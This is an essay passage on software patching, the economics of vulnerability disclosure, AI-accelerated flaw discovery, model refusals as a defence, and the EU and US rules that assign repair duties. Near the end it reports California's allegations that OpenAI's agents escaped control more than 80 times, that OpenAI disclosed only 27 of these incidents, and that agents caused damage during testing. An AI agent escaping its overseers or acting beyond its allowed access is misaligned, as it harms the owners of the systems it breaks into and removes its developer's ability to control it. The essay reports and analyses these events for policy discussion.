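The general worry about rushed patches is still reasonable. Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, the co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. He has a commercial interest, but the NCSC's December advice to patch within hours leaves little time for testing.

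### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, an organisation installs a patch on a few machines first and continues only if they keep working. If they don't, it can roll back to the previous version.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once instead of in stages, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. A rollback works only if the machine can still receive it, and rolling back a security patch also restores the flaw it fixed.

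Patching in stages leaves some servers vulnerable for longer. For example, a hypothetical company with 1,000 servers might patch 10 immediately, another 90 after one day, another 400 after three days and the last 500 after seven. A patch that breaks machines within hours would then stop 10 servers instead of 1,000, but the average server would stay vulnerable for an extra 4.8 days.

Microsoft's outage shows how a staged rollout can miss a defect. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration that the company's email service uses. The defect caused trouble only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. More than 80% of the servers then stopped responding, according to Price's *Microsoft reveals hidden bug behind global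 Outlook and Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

The defect had been in place since July, so a trial of a few days on a few servers would probably not have revealed it. iTnews reports in *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* that laboratory tests missed it, partly because newer servers were more vulnerable than the ones in the laboratory. After several months of further changes, it's also harder to know which change to undo.

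### How long to test

An organisation should keep testing a patch as long as another day of testing prevents more harm than another day of exposure adds. How long to test depends heavily on how likely an attack is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an untested patch for the hospital's file-sharing server has a 4% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and that each day of testing halves that chance. The expected cost of an outage starts at $20,000, so the first day of testing saves $10,000, the second $5,000 and the third $2,500. A successful attack would cost $5 million.

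| Situation | Chance of a successful attack per day | Expected cost of a day's delay | Worthwhile testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server open to the internet, no known attacks | 0.1% | $5,000 | One or two days |
| Same server, attackers already using the flaw | 1% | $50,000 | None |
| Server off the internet, no known attacks | 0.01% | $500 | Five days |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the hospital should install the patch at once and accept some risk of an outage. If it has taken the server off the internet, it can test the patch for most of a week before installing it. A compensating control like this can therefore make patching safer as well as less urgent.

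If a failed patch to an industrial controller could injure people or stop a city's water, the operator might sensibly test it for months. That delay is defensible only if other protections keep attackers out in the meantime. A hospital deciding when to patch also has to guess the risk of attack, which AI may raise faster than anyone notices.

### When the flaw is in a shared standard

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. The flaw in wolfSSL was a mistake in one program, so correcting that program fixed it. A weakness in the mathematics itself would affect every program that correctly follows the standard, and no supplier could fix it alone.

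This became a practical problem on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the methods. The companies reported them to the US government and do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

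The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that can also withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST's published standards for it rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The agency also wants them to build systems that let them replace one cryptographic method with another without rebuilding the rest.

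Replacement takes years because an organisation has to find every program and device that uses the old method. Two computers can communicate only if both support the same method, so a bank that adopts the new one has to keep accepting the old one until its customers' devices support the new one too. Some devices have the old method built into their hardware. Replacement therefore faces all the obstacles described above for controllers, medical devices and old products at the same time.

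Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. That is at most about seven months away. Open models have trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by roughly the same amount of time. The lag in mathematical research may be quite different, but if it is similar, the two companies would finish at about the time others could find the same weaknesses, and organisations with fewer engineers would finish much later.

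Until then, secrecy and refusals have to carry much of the burden. The companies have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Because of the secrecy, however, outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat.

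The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they defend continuing the research. Their statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. According to Anthropic, she wrote that week that adversaries could make similar discoveries even if legitimate researchers slowed down.

Her argument is strong where defenders still have something to learn. Cryptographers trust methods, including the post-quantum standards, because many people have tried and failed to break them. If those standards had a weakness, it would be far better to find it before the whole internet moved to them.

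The case for slowing down is stronger when the research would turn a known weakness into a practical attack. Defenders already know they need to replace the affected methods, so a finished attack might tell them little more, and someone could steal it. But they may need some of that research to decide which systems to replace first. Limiting who sees the results, as the companies have done, keeps the knowledge and reduces the risk of theft, but doesn't remove it. Both companies also have an interest in continuing research that shows what their models can do.

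### What compensating controls can do in the meantime

Hendrix and Faler record that in May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". That same month, Anthropic recommended secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, because these help whether or not a patch arrives in time.

| Control | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the internet | Stops outsiders from reaching the system directly | The public needs the service, or the attacker is already inside |
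| Isolation | Stops an attacker from moving between internal systems | Staff or the maker need a connection, or someone carries in an infected USB stick |
| Multi-factor authentication | Asks for a second proof of identity, so a stolen password isn't enough | The flaw lets an attacker skip the login |
| Logging | Helps defenders notice and trace an attack | Nobody reads the logs in time |

WannaCry is good evidence for the first of these controls. The National Audit Office found that hospitals could have avoided infection by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, whether or not they had installed the patch. A firewall decides which connections may enter a network, so the same rule would have protected both supported and unsupported machines.

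It is hard to keep a system completely isolated. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, could spread on USB sticks, and it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. Most owners also have to allow some network traffic. A hospital scanner has to send its images to doctors, and the maker may need remote access to maintain it. If the hospital puts all its systems behind one gateway, attackers have only one device to break into, and they already exploit many flaws in network equipment.

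Multi-factor authentication would have done more against the attackers in Anthropic's September report who used stolen passwords than against those who exploited unpatched devices. It is not a substitute for a patch if the flaw lets an attacker in without logging in.

Monitoring can limit the damage after every other control has failed. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account. But defenders have to react quickly. The fastest AI run through AISI's Zero Energy network took just over five hours, so a team that reads its logs only in the morning could discover an attack that finished overnight.

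These controls help least when the weakness is in cryptography. A bank can take a vulnerable server off the internet, but it still has to exchange messages with its customers over networks it doesn't control. If an attacker records those messages and later breaks their encryption, the attacker can read them even if the bank has since switched to a stronger method.

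## When faster discovery makes software safer

A patch helps users only if it prevents more attacks than it causes. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that many patches might fail this test. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, and many users install the fix late. If no attacker would have found the flaw independently, finding and fixing it leads to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

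### Would attackers have found the same flaw?

Rescorla compared the two choices of someone who has just found a flaw. If the finder discloses it, attackers exploit it against users who haven't installed the patch, at a cost *P*. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw too. That attacker first exploits it in secret, at a cost *S*. Eventually someone notices, the flaw becomes public, and the cost *P* follows anyway. If *r* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

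*r*(*S* + *P*) > *P*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that secret attacks would cost $2 million and attacks after disclosure $3 million. Disclosure then helps only if *r* is above 60%. If users installed patches so quickly that attacks after disclosure cost $500,000, disclosure would help whenever *r* is above 20%. Rescorla wrote that automatic patching would make disclosure look better, and that attackers who quickly turn patches into exploits make it look worse.

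He then looked for signs that searching was using up the supply of flaws. In four operating systems of the time, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, the rate of discovery showed no clear decline. If the supply is almost endless, two searchers will rarely find the same flaw. Even his estimate most favourable to disclosure implies only about a 22% chance that somebody would find a given flaw within a year.

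This reasoning assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. A critic replied that, in his experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. In a mailing-list thread also called *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, was one of two studies in 2017 that measured rediscovery directly. It examined a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no patch when the group found them. Other people typically found and disclosed about 0.9% of the flaws in such a collection within 90 days and 5.7% within a year. Over the full 14 years of data, the figure was 40%.

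*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery among more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had been reported by at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. These figures are revised. The authors had first counted some duplicates produced by Google's automated testing, and they lowered their estimates for Chrome and Firefox after checking the records by hand.

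The studies measured different things. RAND missed any flaw that a second group found and also kept secret, so its rate is probably too low. Herr and colleagues counted people who report flaws. Many of them search the same popular programs for the same rewards, so their discoveries may overlap more with each other's than with a spy agency's. On either estimate, most flaws had only one known finder. With the invented costs above, disclosure would have failed Rescorla's test at RAND's one-year rate and at the overall rate of 12.7%, even with fast patching. At Android's 21.9%, it would have passed narrowly, and only with fast patching.

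Ablon and Bogart add an argument that doesn't depend on *r*. If a program has so many flaws that an attacker can always find another, repairing one gives users only modest protection. This is a good objection to occasional searches by a few people, but it has less force against a model that searches a whole program and lets the program's developers remove hundreds of flaws in one release.

### When both sides search with AI

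Duplicate reports suggest that *r* has risen. *Security bugs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, described independent groups reporting the same AI-found flaw before its embargo ended. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote on the oss-sec mailing list in May that people had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once, well above the 2017 rates for Chrome and Firefox. But another contributor to the list saw little evidence of duplicates, having sent about a dozen reports to one major project without hearing of any.

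*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could rediscover 95 flaws that the researchers' company, AISLE, had found with its own AI system. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62. An attacker wouldn't need a leading model to repeat much of AISLE's work. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, which removes a large part of the search. The models also did much worse on code in C, the language of much basic internet software. The median model found 31% of the flaws in C code.

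Flaws found by a much stronger model are harder to rediscover. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether public models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none, even though the test pointed them to the right file. Six flaws is a tiny sample, and newer models would probably do better.

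Models also tend to miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents that review changes to a program. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes were independent. This contradicts Rescorla's assumption in a way that favours defenders. If models tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches with the attacker's model, or a similar one, removes many of the flaws the attacker would have found, and those left over are disproportionately ones the attacker's model will also miss.

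The chance that an attacker will rediscover a flaw therefore depends on how the finder's model compares with the attacker's. The chance is high if an open model can find the flaw. If only the strongest restricted model can find it, the chance is low at first and rises as open models catch up.

AI has also changed *P*, the harm from attacks after disclosure, because models can turn a published patch into an exploit. So far the effect on the average flaw looks small. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing had led to 126 published flaws by about mid-year, with one confirmed attack. But attackers had had little time to use most of them.

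Mosk restates Rescorla's condition in modern terms, saying that finding a flaw has value only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. If Samba's rate of about a third also held for attackers, disclosure would pass the test in the fast-patching example, where *r* must exceed 20%, but fail it in the slow-patching example, where *r* must exceed 60%. AI has strengthened the case for searching for flaws, but much of the benefit depends on how soon they are fixed.

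### When reports arrive faster than repairs

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the repair of software flaws as a queue. The backlog stays stable only if, over the long run, the team repairs flaws faster than actionable reports arrive.

If a project gets 40 actionable reports a month and repairs 25 flaws, its backlog grows by 15 reports a month. After five months, 75 reports are waiting, and if the team takes them in order, a new one waits about 90 days. After a year, the wait is more than seven months. If a better model raised the number of reports to 60 a month and the team still repaired only 25 flaws, the wait would reach 90 days in just over two months.

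In Faghani's model, an overloaded team also gets worse at sorting reports, so it fixes minor flaws while serious ones remain open. A project could reduce this harm by repairing the most dangerous flaws first, but someone has to identify them.

The same equations give a more hopeful result for the long run, because no one can keep finding flaws faster than programmers add them. Suppose a large program gains 20 flaws a month and searchers find 1% of the unknown ones each month. The number of unknown flaws settles at 2,000, where discoveries match additions. If AI raises the discovery rate to 8% a month, the number settles at 250. Reports eventually fall back to 20 a month, and attackers have an eighth as many unknown flaws to look for.

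Between the two levels, searchers find an extra 1,750 flaws. If all of them need patches, a team that can repair 25 flaws a month can spare only five of those repairs for the backlog, so clearing it takes 29 years. A team that can repair 60 a month needs less than four years. Faster discovery eventually makes the program safer, but for most of those 29 years the slower team has a long list of known, unrepaired flaws that attackers may find or steal.

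Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through networks of 260 systems over 70 time steps. Unrepaired flaws made each system easier to compromise, and each compromised system endangered its neighbours. One test used a network with a few heavily connected hubs and discovery at eight times the normal speed. It compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation. Segmentation isolates parts of a network from each other, and here it weakened the connections by 60%. The results are averages over 32 runs.

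| Measure | Doubled repair | Segmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 0.330 | 0.883 | 0.343 |
| Risk, weighted by each system's importance | 0.657 | 0.828 | 0.623 |
| Time steps until attackers hold 20% of the network | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Faghani concludes in the abstract that segmentation can limit the spread of an attack better than faster repair in networks with hubs, but the table shows the opposite for such a network. Doubling the repair rate leaves a risk of 0.657, compared with 0.828 for segmentation. Doing both lowers the risk only slightly more than doubling the repair rate alone.

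A real organisation can't use either result to decide what to buy first, because the data are synthetic and doubling repair may cost far more than weakening connections by 60%. Segmentation also protects systems that nobody can patch, and the simulation doesn't represent those systems separately. But the figures don't support substituting segmentation for repair where repair is possible.

### Keeping discovery and patching in step

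A defender with plenty of repair capacity can still lose by finding flaws too slowly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines a patching queue with a model of how attackers gather around a flaw. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, and leaves after exploiting it. The number of attackers can keep growing until the defender has found the flaw, reached it in the queue and patched it.

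The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the crowd's growth rate is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and the effective patching rate. The effective patching rate is the team's patching capacity minus the rate at which new flaws appear. The lower of discovery and effective patching therefore limits how fast the crowd can grow, and raising the higher one doesn't change that limit.

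The authors then double the effect of AI on both sides.

| Rate in the model | Baseline | AI doubled for attackers and defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the attacker crowd | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by the defender | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | No upper limit |

At the baseline, patching is the slower defence but still outpaces the attackers. After the doubling, patching is very fast, but the crowd of attackers grows faster than the defender discovers flaws. "No upper limit" describes an average, which grows without limit because a few flaws stay open for a very long time. Real attackers would run out of machines to attack. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite.

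An earlier model, in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), had a more reassuring result. The typical number of open flaws stayed the same when both sides sped up fourfold, and grew only when attackers alone sped up. The results differ because the two models speed up different things. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers join, from 0.40 to 0.80, but keep the rate at which they leave at 0.25, so the crowd's growth more than triples. If attackers also left twice as fast and programmers also created flaws twice as fast, everything would happen in half the time and the average would remain 34. Whether equal progress on both sides is enough therefore depends on whether AI mainly brings in more attackers or makes each one finish sooner.

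Cosandal and colleagues also find that the best way to split a fixed budget between discovery and patching is to make the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. Patching needs the larger share because it first has to keep up with new flaws. In one of their examples, patching gets 0.5 and discovery 0.2. This assumes that a unit of patching costs the same as a unit of discovery, which is unlikely when a model can search code overnight and a volunteer has to review each patch. In open-source software, where confirmed flaws already go unreported or unrepaired for months, more money for searching would do little until repair catches up.

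### A simple timing rule

None of these models includes refusals. Faghani measures a flaw's exposure as the repair time minus the time attackers need to develop an exploit. Subtracting the delay that refusals cause gives a simple rule, which is an illustration and not a tested result:

exposure = max(0, repair time − attacker's development time − delay caused by refusals)

The clock starts when the attacker learns of the flaw, and repair ends when the owner has installed the patch.

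In some cases, AI has already removed most of the time attackers need to develop an exploit. The exploit writers in RAND's study took a median of 22 days. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker first ran code on a victim's system in under four hours and later compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. If repair takes 60 days, cutting development from 22 days to four hours adds almost 22 days of exposure. Any further speed-up can add only four more hours, so exposure then depends almost entirely on how fast people repair flaws and how long refusals delay attackers.

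Suppose repair takes 60 days and an attacker with AI needs 3 days to build an exploit. The software is then exposed for 57 days. Repairing it 30 days faster cuts the exposure to 27 days, and so does a refusal that delays the attacker by 30 days. The two defences are equally good against this attacker, but they differ against others.

| Attacker | Days exposed with no change | With a 30-day delay from refusals | With repair 30 days faster |
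|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the model that refuses | 57 | 27 | 27 |
| Has another model that is just as good | 57 | 57 | 27 |
| Writes the exploit by hand in 22 days | 38 | 38 | 8 |

If all three want to attack the hospital from the earlier example, refusals leave it exposed for 57 days, because they don't delay anyone who has another model. Refusals still lower the hospital's risk by reducing the number of attackers it faces in the first month, but an installed patch stops all three.

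By refusing requests, a single developer can delay everyone who depends on its model, for every flaw and at every hospital at once. A table for one flaw can't show this advantage. To gain the same 30 days through patching, thousands of owners would have to install each patch a month sooner.

### What favours each defence

The rule can also include the harm that refusals do to defenders. Let *s* be the share of attackers who depend on the model, *d* the number of days by which refusals delay them, and *h* the number of days by which the same refusals slow down repair. Provided that the delay doesn't exceed the exposure, refusals reduce the average exposure by

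*s* × *d* − *h* days.

If 40% of attackers depend on the model and refusals delay them by 30 days, average exposure falls by 12 days, as long as defenders lose no time. If refusals also slow repair by 5 days, the reduction shrinks to 7 days. If they slow it by 20 days, average exposure rises by 8 days. This is because slower repair leaves defenders exposed to every attacker for longer, while refusals delay only the attackers who need the model. Repair that is ten days faster reduces exposure to all attackers by ten days.

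The average gives every attacker equal weight, which is sometimes wrong. If the few who depend on the model would do the most damage, for example because they want to shut down hospitals but lack the skill to do it alone, *s* should reflect their share of the expected damage.

Refusals are the better defence when most dangerous attackers depend on the model, a patch is a long way off, and honest defenders seldom need the same help or can easily get it through vetting. Repair is better under the opposite conditions. The balance shifts towards repair as open models catch up, usually within about half a year, because *s* falls and the same refusal protects fewer people.

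### An auto-updating browser

Suppose a browser's makers patch a flaw within ten days and most users get the update two days later. If attackers need three days to build an exploit, those users are exposed for up to nine days. A model's refusals can prevent at most that exposure, and only to attackers who depend on the model. Refusing to search the browser's code could do far more harm than it prevented, since Mozilla has used such searches to fix hundreds of flaws. Patching should be the main defence, and models should help with it.

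Refusing requests for complete exploits makes sense as long as open models are far worse at writing them than the best closed models, as they still were in July. Refusing does little once a fix is public if an open model can build an exploit from it, as GLM-5.3 did for Firefox. The browser's makers then gain more from shipping the update as soon as they publish the fix than from models refusing.

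### A volunteer-run library

The project with 40 reports and 25 repairs a month might be a library, code that many other programs include. A new report waits 90 days, and if those programs then take 30 days to ship the corrected code, repair takes at least 120 days. Refusals could therefore reduce far more exposure here than in the browser case.

Restrictions on the public could also slow repairs, because the volunteers who maintain the library need a capable model to check reports and to write and test patches. If AI and extra reviewers doubled the library's capacity to 50 repairs a month, the 90-day wait would immediately fall to 45 days. The backlog would then shrink by ten a month and disappear in seven and a half months. Restrictions on the public should therefore come with access for the maintainers.

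During those months, refusals have to protect the library's users from flaws that only restricted models can find. Refusals don't protect against flaws that an open model can find, so maintainers should repair those first when the severity is similar. A maintainer could check whether a flaw is in this group by running a cheap open model on the suspect file. If the model finds the flaw, an attacker probably can too. If the model misses it, that is weaker evidence that attackers will miss it, because Simecek and colleagues found that models often miss a flaw in one attempt and find it in another.

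How fast the corrected library protects people depends on where they use it. Bagnall points out that some programs on his colleagues' workstations update automatically, while some engineers seem to work full time on planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. He suggests that such projects may need different security processes.

### A hospital device

Suppose a hospital scanner can't receive a patch and the hospital will replace it in five years. Refusals that delay attackers by 180 days would still leave it exposed for about four and a half years. RAND's researchers call flaws in products that nobody maintains "immortal". Their data show a 40% rediscovery rate over 14 years, which suggests that even a low annual rate matters over several years.

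Isolating this scanner from the rest of the network might protect it for its whole life, which neither refusing nor patching can do. If the hospital can isolate it in 60 days, that figure replaces the repair time in the rule. Refusals that delay attackers by 180 days would then hold off those who depend on the model until the scanner is isolated. Other attackers could still reach it for up to 57 days, so the hospital should disconnect whatever it can on the first day.

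### A request to attack a named victim

Suppose a user asks a model to break into a particular clinic and copy its patient records. The rule for a single flaw no longer applies, because the model could get in through any flaw it finds or with a stolen password, so repairing one program wouldn't be enough to protect the clinic.

Defenders lose almost nothing when a model refuses such a request. The main exception is a professional tester with the clinic's permission, who can apply for vetted access. Because *h* is close to zero, refusing is right even if *s* is very small. Anthropic's draft scale would rate a bypass that led to this help as harmless if an open model offered the same help. That rating is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix the bypass, but it isn't a reason to allow the request, because refusing still delays an attacker by perhaps an hour while they switch models.

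## Who must repair, and who pays

Repairing a flaw takes time and money, which may come from different people. A volunteer can write a patch while a bank that uses the software pays for the work. The law can also require one party to repair a flaw and another to pay for it.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. People who have to pay for harm will prevent it whenever prevention costs them less, so making that party liable minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

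Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells a program to 1,000 customers, and a flaw gives each customer a 1% chance of losing $500,000 to an attacker. The total expected loss is $5 million. The company could write a patch for $50,000 and each customer could install it for $500, so repair would cost $550,000. Isolating the customers' servers, at $2,000 each, would cost $2 million. Repair is cheaper, but it depends on customers installing the patch. The company should therefore be liable until it releases the patch, and a customer who then fails to install it within a reasonable time should be liable for the resulting losses. The customer's liability matters most when other people suffer the loss, such as patients whose records an attacker steals.

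A model developer can't repair another company's program, but it can refuse to help attackers. When someone asks a model to break into a named clinic, refusing hinders almost no legitimate work, so the developer is the party that can most easily prevent that use of its model. This is less often true of requests to search code for vulnerabilities, because refusing them also slows defenders. The developer's responsibility is clearest for damage its own agents do during testing, since nobody else can isolate or stop them.

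Only the organisation running the software can install a patch on its machines or disconnect them. Some hospital scanners can't receive updates, however, and their manufacturers could probably have added an update system for much less per device than hospitals now spend on isolating them. The manufacturers should therefore be liable for that design, although the hospitals still have to isolate the scanners.

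### Why volunteers are different

Suppose the flaw is in a free library that one unpaid person maintains and 200 companies include in their products. The maintainer knows the code best and could probably write the patch in the fewest hours. On a simple reading of the principle, the maintainer should be liable.

But a software vendor facing liability can raise its prices, buy insurance or hire programmers. The maintainer has no income from the library, so the sensible response would be to stop maintaining it. The 200 companies would then have to repair it themselves. If each spent $50,000 on its own patch, they would spend $10 million in total, whereas sharing one $50,000 patch would cost each company $250.

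The cheapest arrangement is therefore for the companies to have the duty to repair the library and to pay the maintainer, or someone else, to do the work. They earn money from the library and can test a patch in their own products. But each company would rather let the other 199 pay. A shared response team such as Akrites makes it easier to pool the work, but a company that contributes nothing still gets the patch.

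### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, divides responsibility in much this way. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives them 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

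This duty covers only flaws that attackers have exploited. If the file-sharing company in the hospital example sold its program in the EU, it wouldn't have to report a flaw that a researcher had found privately and no attacker had used. China's two-day rule covers flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so it gives the authorities many more unpatched flaws to keep secret. The EU reports are still sensitive, because some will describe unpatched flaws. In exceptional circumstances, the national response team that receives a report can delay sharing it with its counterparts in other countries.

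The duty to repair starts later, on 11 December 2027, when most of the Act begins to apply (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026, *Certifying Ghosts*). Manufacturers will then have to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", distribute security updates and check the components they take from others. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes manufacturers as responsible for a product's "full operational lifecycle", but the Act ties the duty to a support period, normally at least five years. A camera that lasts ten years could therefore spend half its life without support. Products put on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the repair duties unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, so the Act will do little for many of the devices already in use.

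Someone who publishes free software without making a business of it isn't a manufacturer under the Act and has no duty to repair. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use count as "stewards", which have lighter duties and face no fines. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), stewards have to report only on products they help to develop. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the reporting system "once applicable", so their duty evidently starts later than the manufacturers'.

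From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to repair the flaw in its own product, report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it writes. This puts most of the cost on the business that sells the product. A volunteer maintainer still has to review the fixes, and 200 manufacturers could each send a different one.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI undermines the Act's assumptions. A product can pass its security assessment and become easy to attack a week later because a model has found an existing flaw. This is a good objection to relying on the certificate, but a weaker one to the repair duty, which continues throughout the support period. A harder problem is that the duty to repair "without delay" sets no number of days, and a manufacturer may have more reports than it can handle. Mayoral-Vilches expects regulators to ask whether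 the manufacturer set sensible priorities and recorded them. He also wants AI agents to check and defend products continuously, and his company, Alias Robotics, develops such agents.

The Act may also give manufacturers a reason not to look for flaws, because it bars them, subject to a risk assessment, from selling products with *known* exploitable ones. But it also requires regular testing. Now that a cheap model can search a whole program, regulators could reasonably treat not using one as a failure to test.

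### Three days to patch

US federal deadlines apply to organisations that run software. On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to set their repair deadlines by risk. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is compulsory for those agencies, but doesn't cover national security systems or some military and intelligence systems. The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

- Can the public internet reach the affected machine?
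- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies must repair a flaw within three days if it is exposed, exploited and open to automated attack, and gives attackers full control. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires those services to adopt matching rules by the same date.

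Three days is much shorter than the 43-day median for full repair in Verizon's report. The directive is practical only because it also lets agencies put off less dangerous repairs. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Patching doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so in certain cases agencies must also check whether anyone broke in before they installed the patch, according to CISA (2026).

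The directive doesn't bind the hospital in the earlier example. If it did, and attackers were already using automated attacks to take full control of the file-sharing server, the hospital would have three days instead of the 35 it took. This deadline makes sense under the cheapest-preventer principle once a patch exists, because only the organisation can install it. Before then, the vendor can do the most, but the directive puts pressure on vendors only through their federal customers' demands.

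### The US clearinghouse

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and other officials to coordinate repair (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop different groups from scanning the same software, confirm the flaws they find, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

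The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and ranking flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* reports that Gold Eagle probably uses VINCE, an existing flaw-reporting system that Carnegie Mellon University helps run. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, listed the Treasury among the bodies managing Gold Eagle.

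Gold Eagle could save maintainers a lot of work if it merges duplicate reports before they arrive. It is less likely to supply the missing programmers. The White House describes it as using the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it will have no new powers to order repairs and no new budget to pay for them. The order tells officials to look for available grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, but not for people to repair them.

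Security experts told Infosecurity Magazine that the programme appeared to do little about the shortage of repair capacity. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) also found experts who thought the government had promised too much, though they expected some help with setting priorities. The launch announcement doesn't say how many flaws have been received or repaired, so it can't be used to test either view.

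Companies may also hesitate to take part. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warns that a bank that reports flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The report proves that the bank knew about a flaw, which looks bad if an attacker uses the flaw before the bank fixes it. Liability for slow repair can therefore discourage the sharing that would make repair faster. A law could reduce this problem by protecting the report from use in court while still holding the bank responsible for unreasonable delay.

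The order places little burden on model developers. Under a voluntary arrangement, they can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The order also rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence for new models.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is trying to use general business law to hold a model developer responsible. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. California still has to prove these allegations.

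In its complaint, California accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models, but alleges that it deliberately leaves them out or removes them in experiments, and that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

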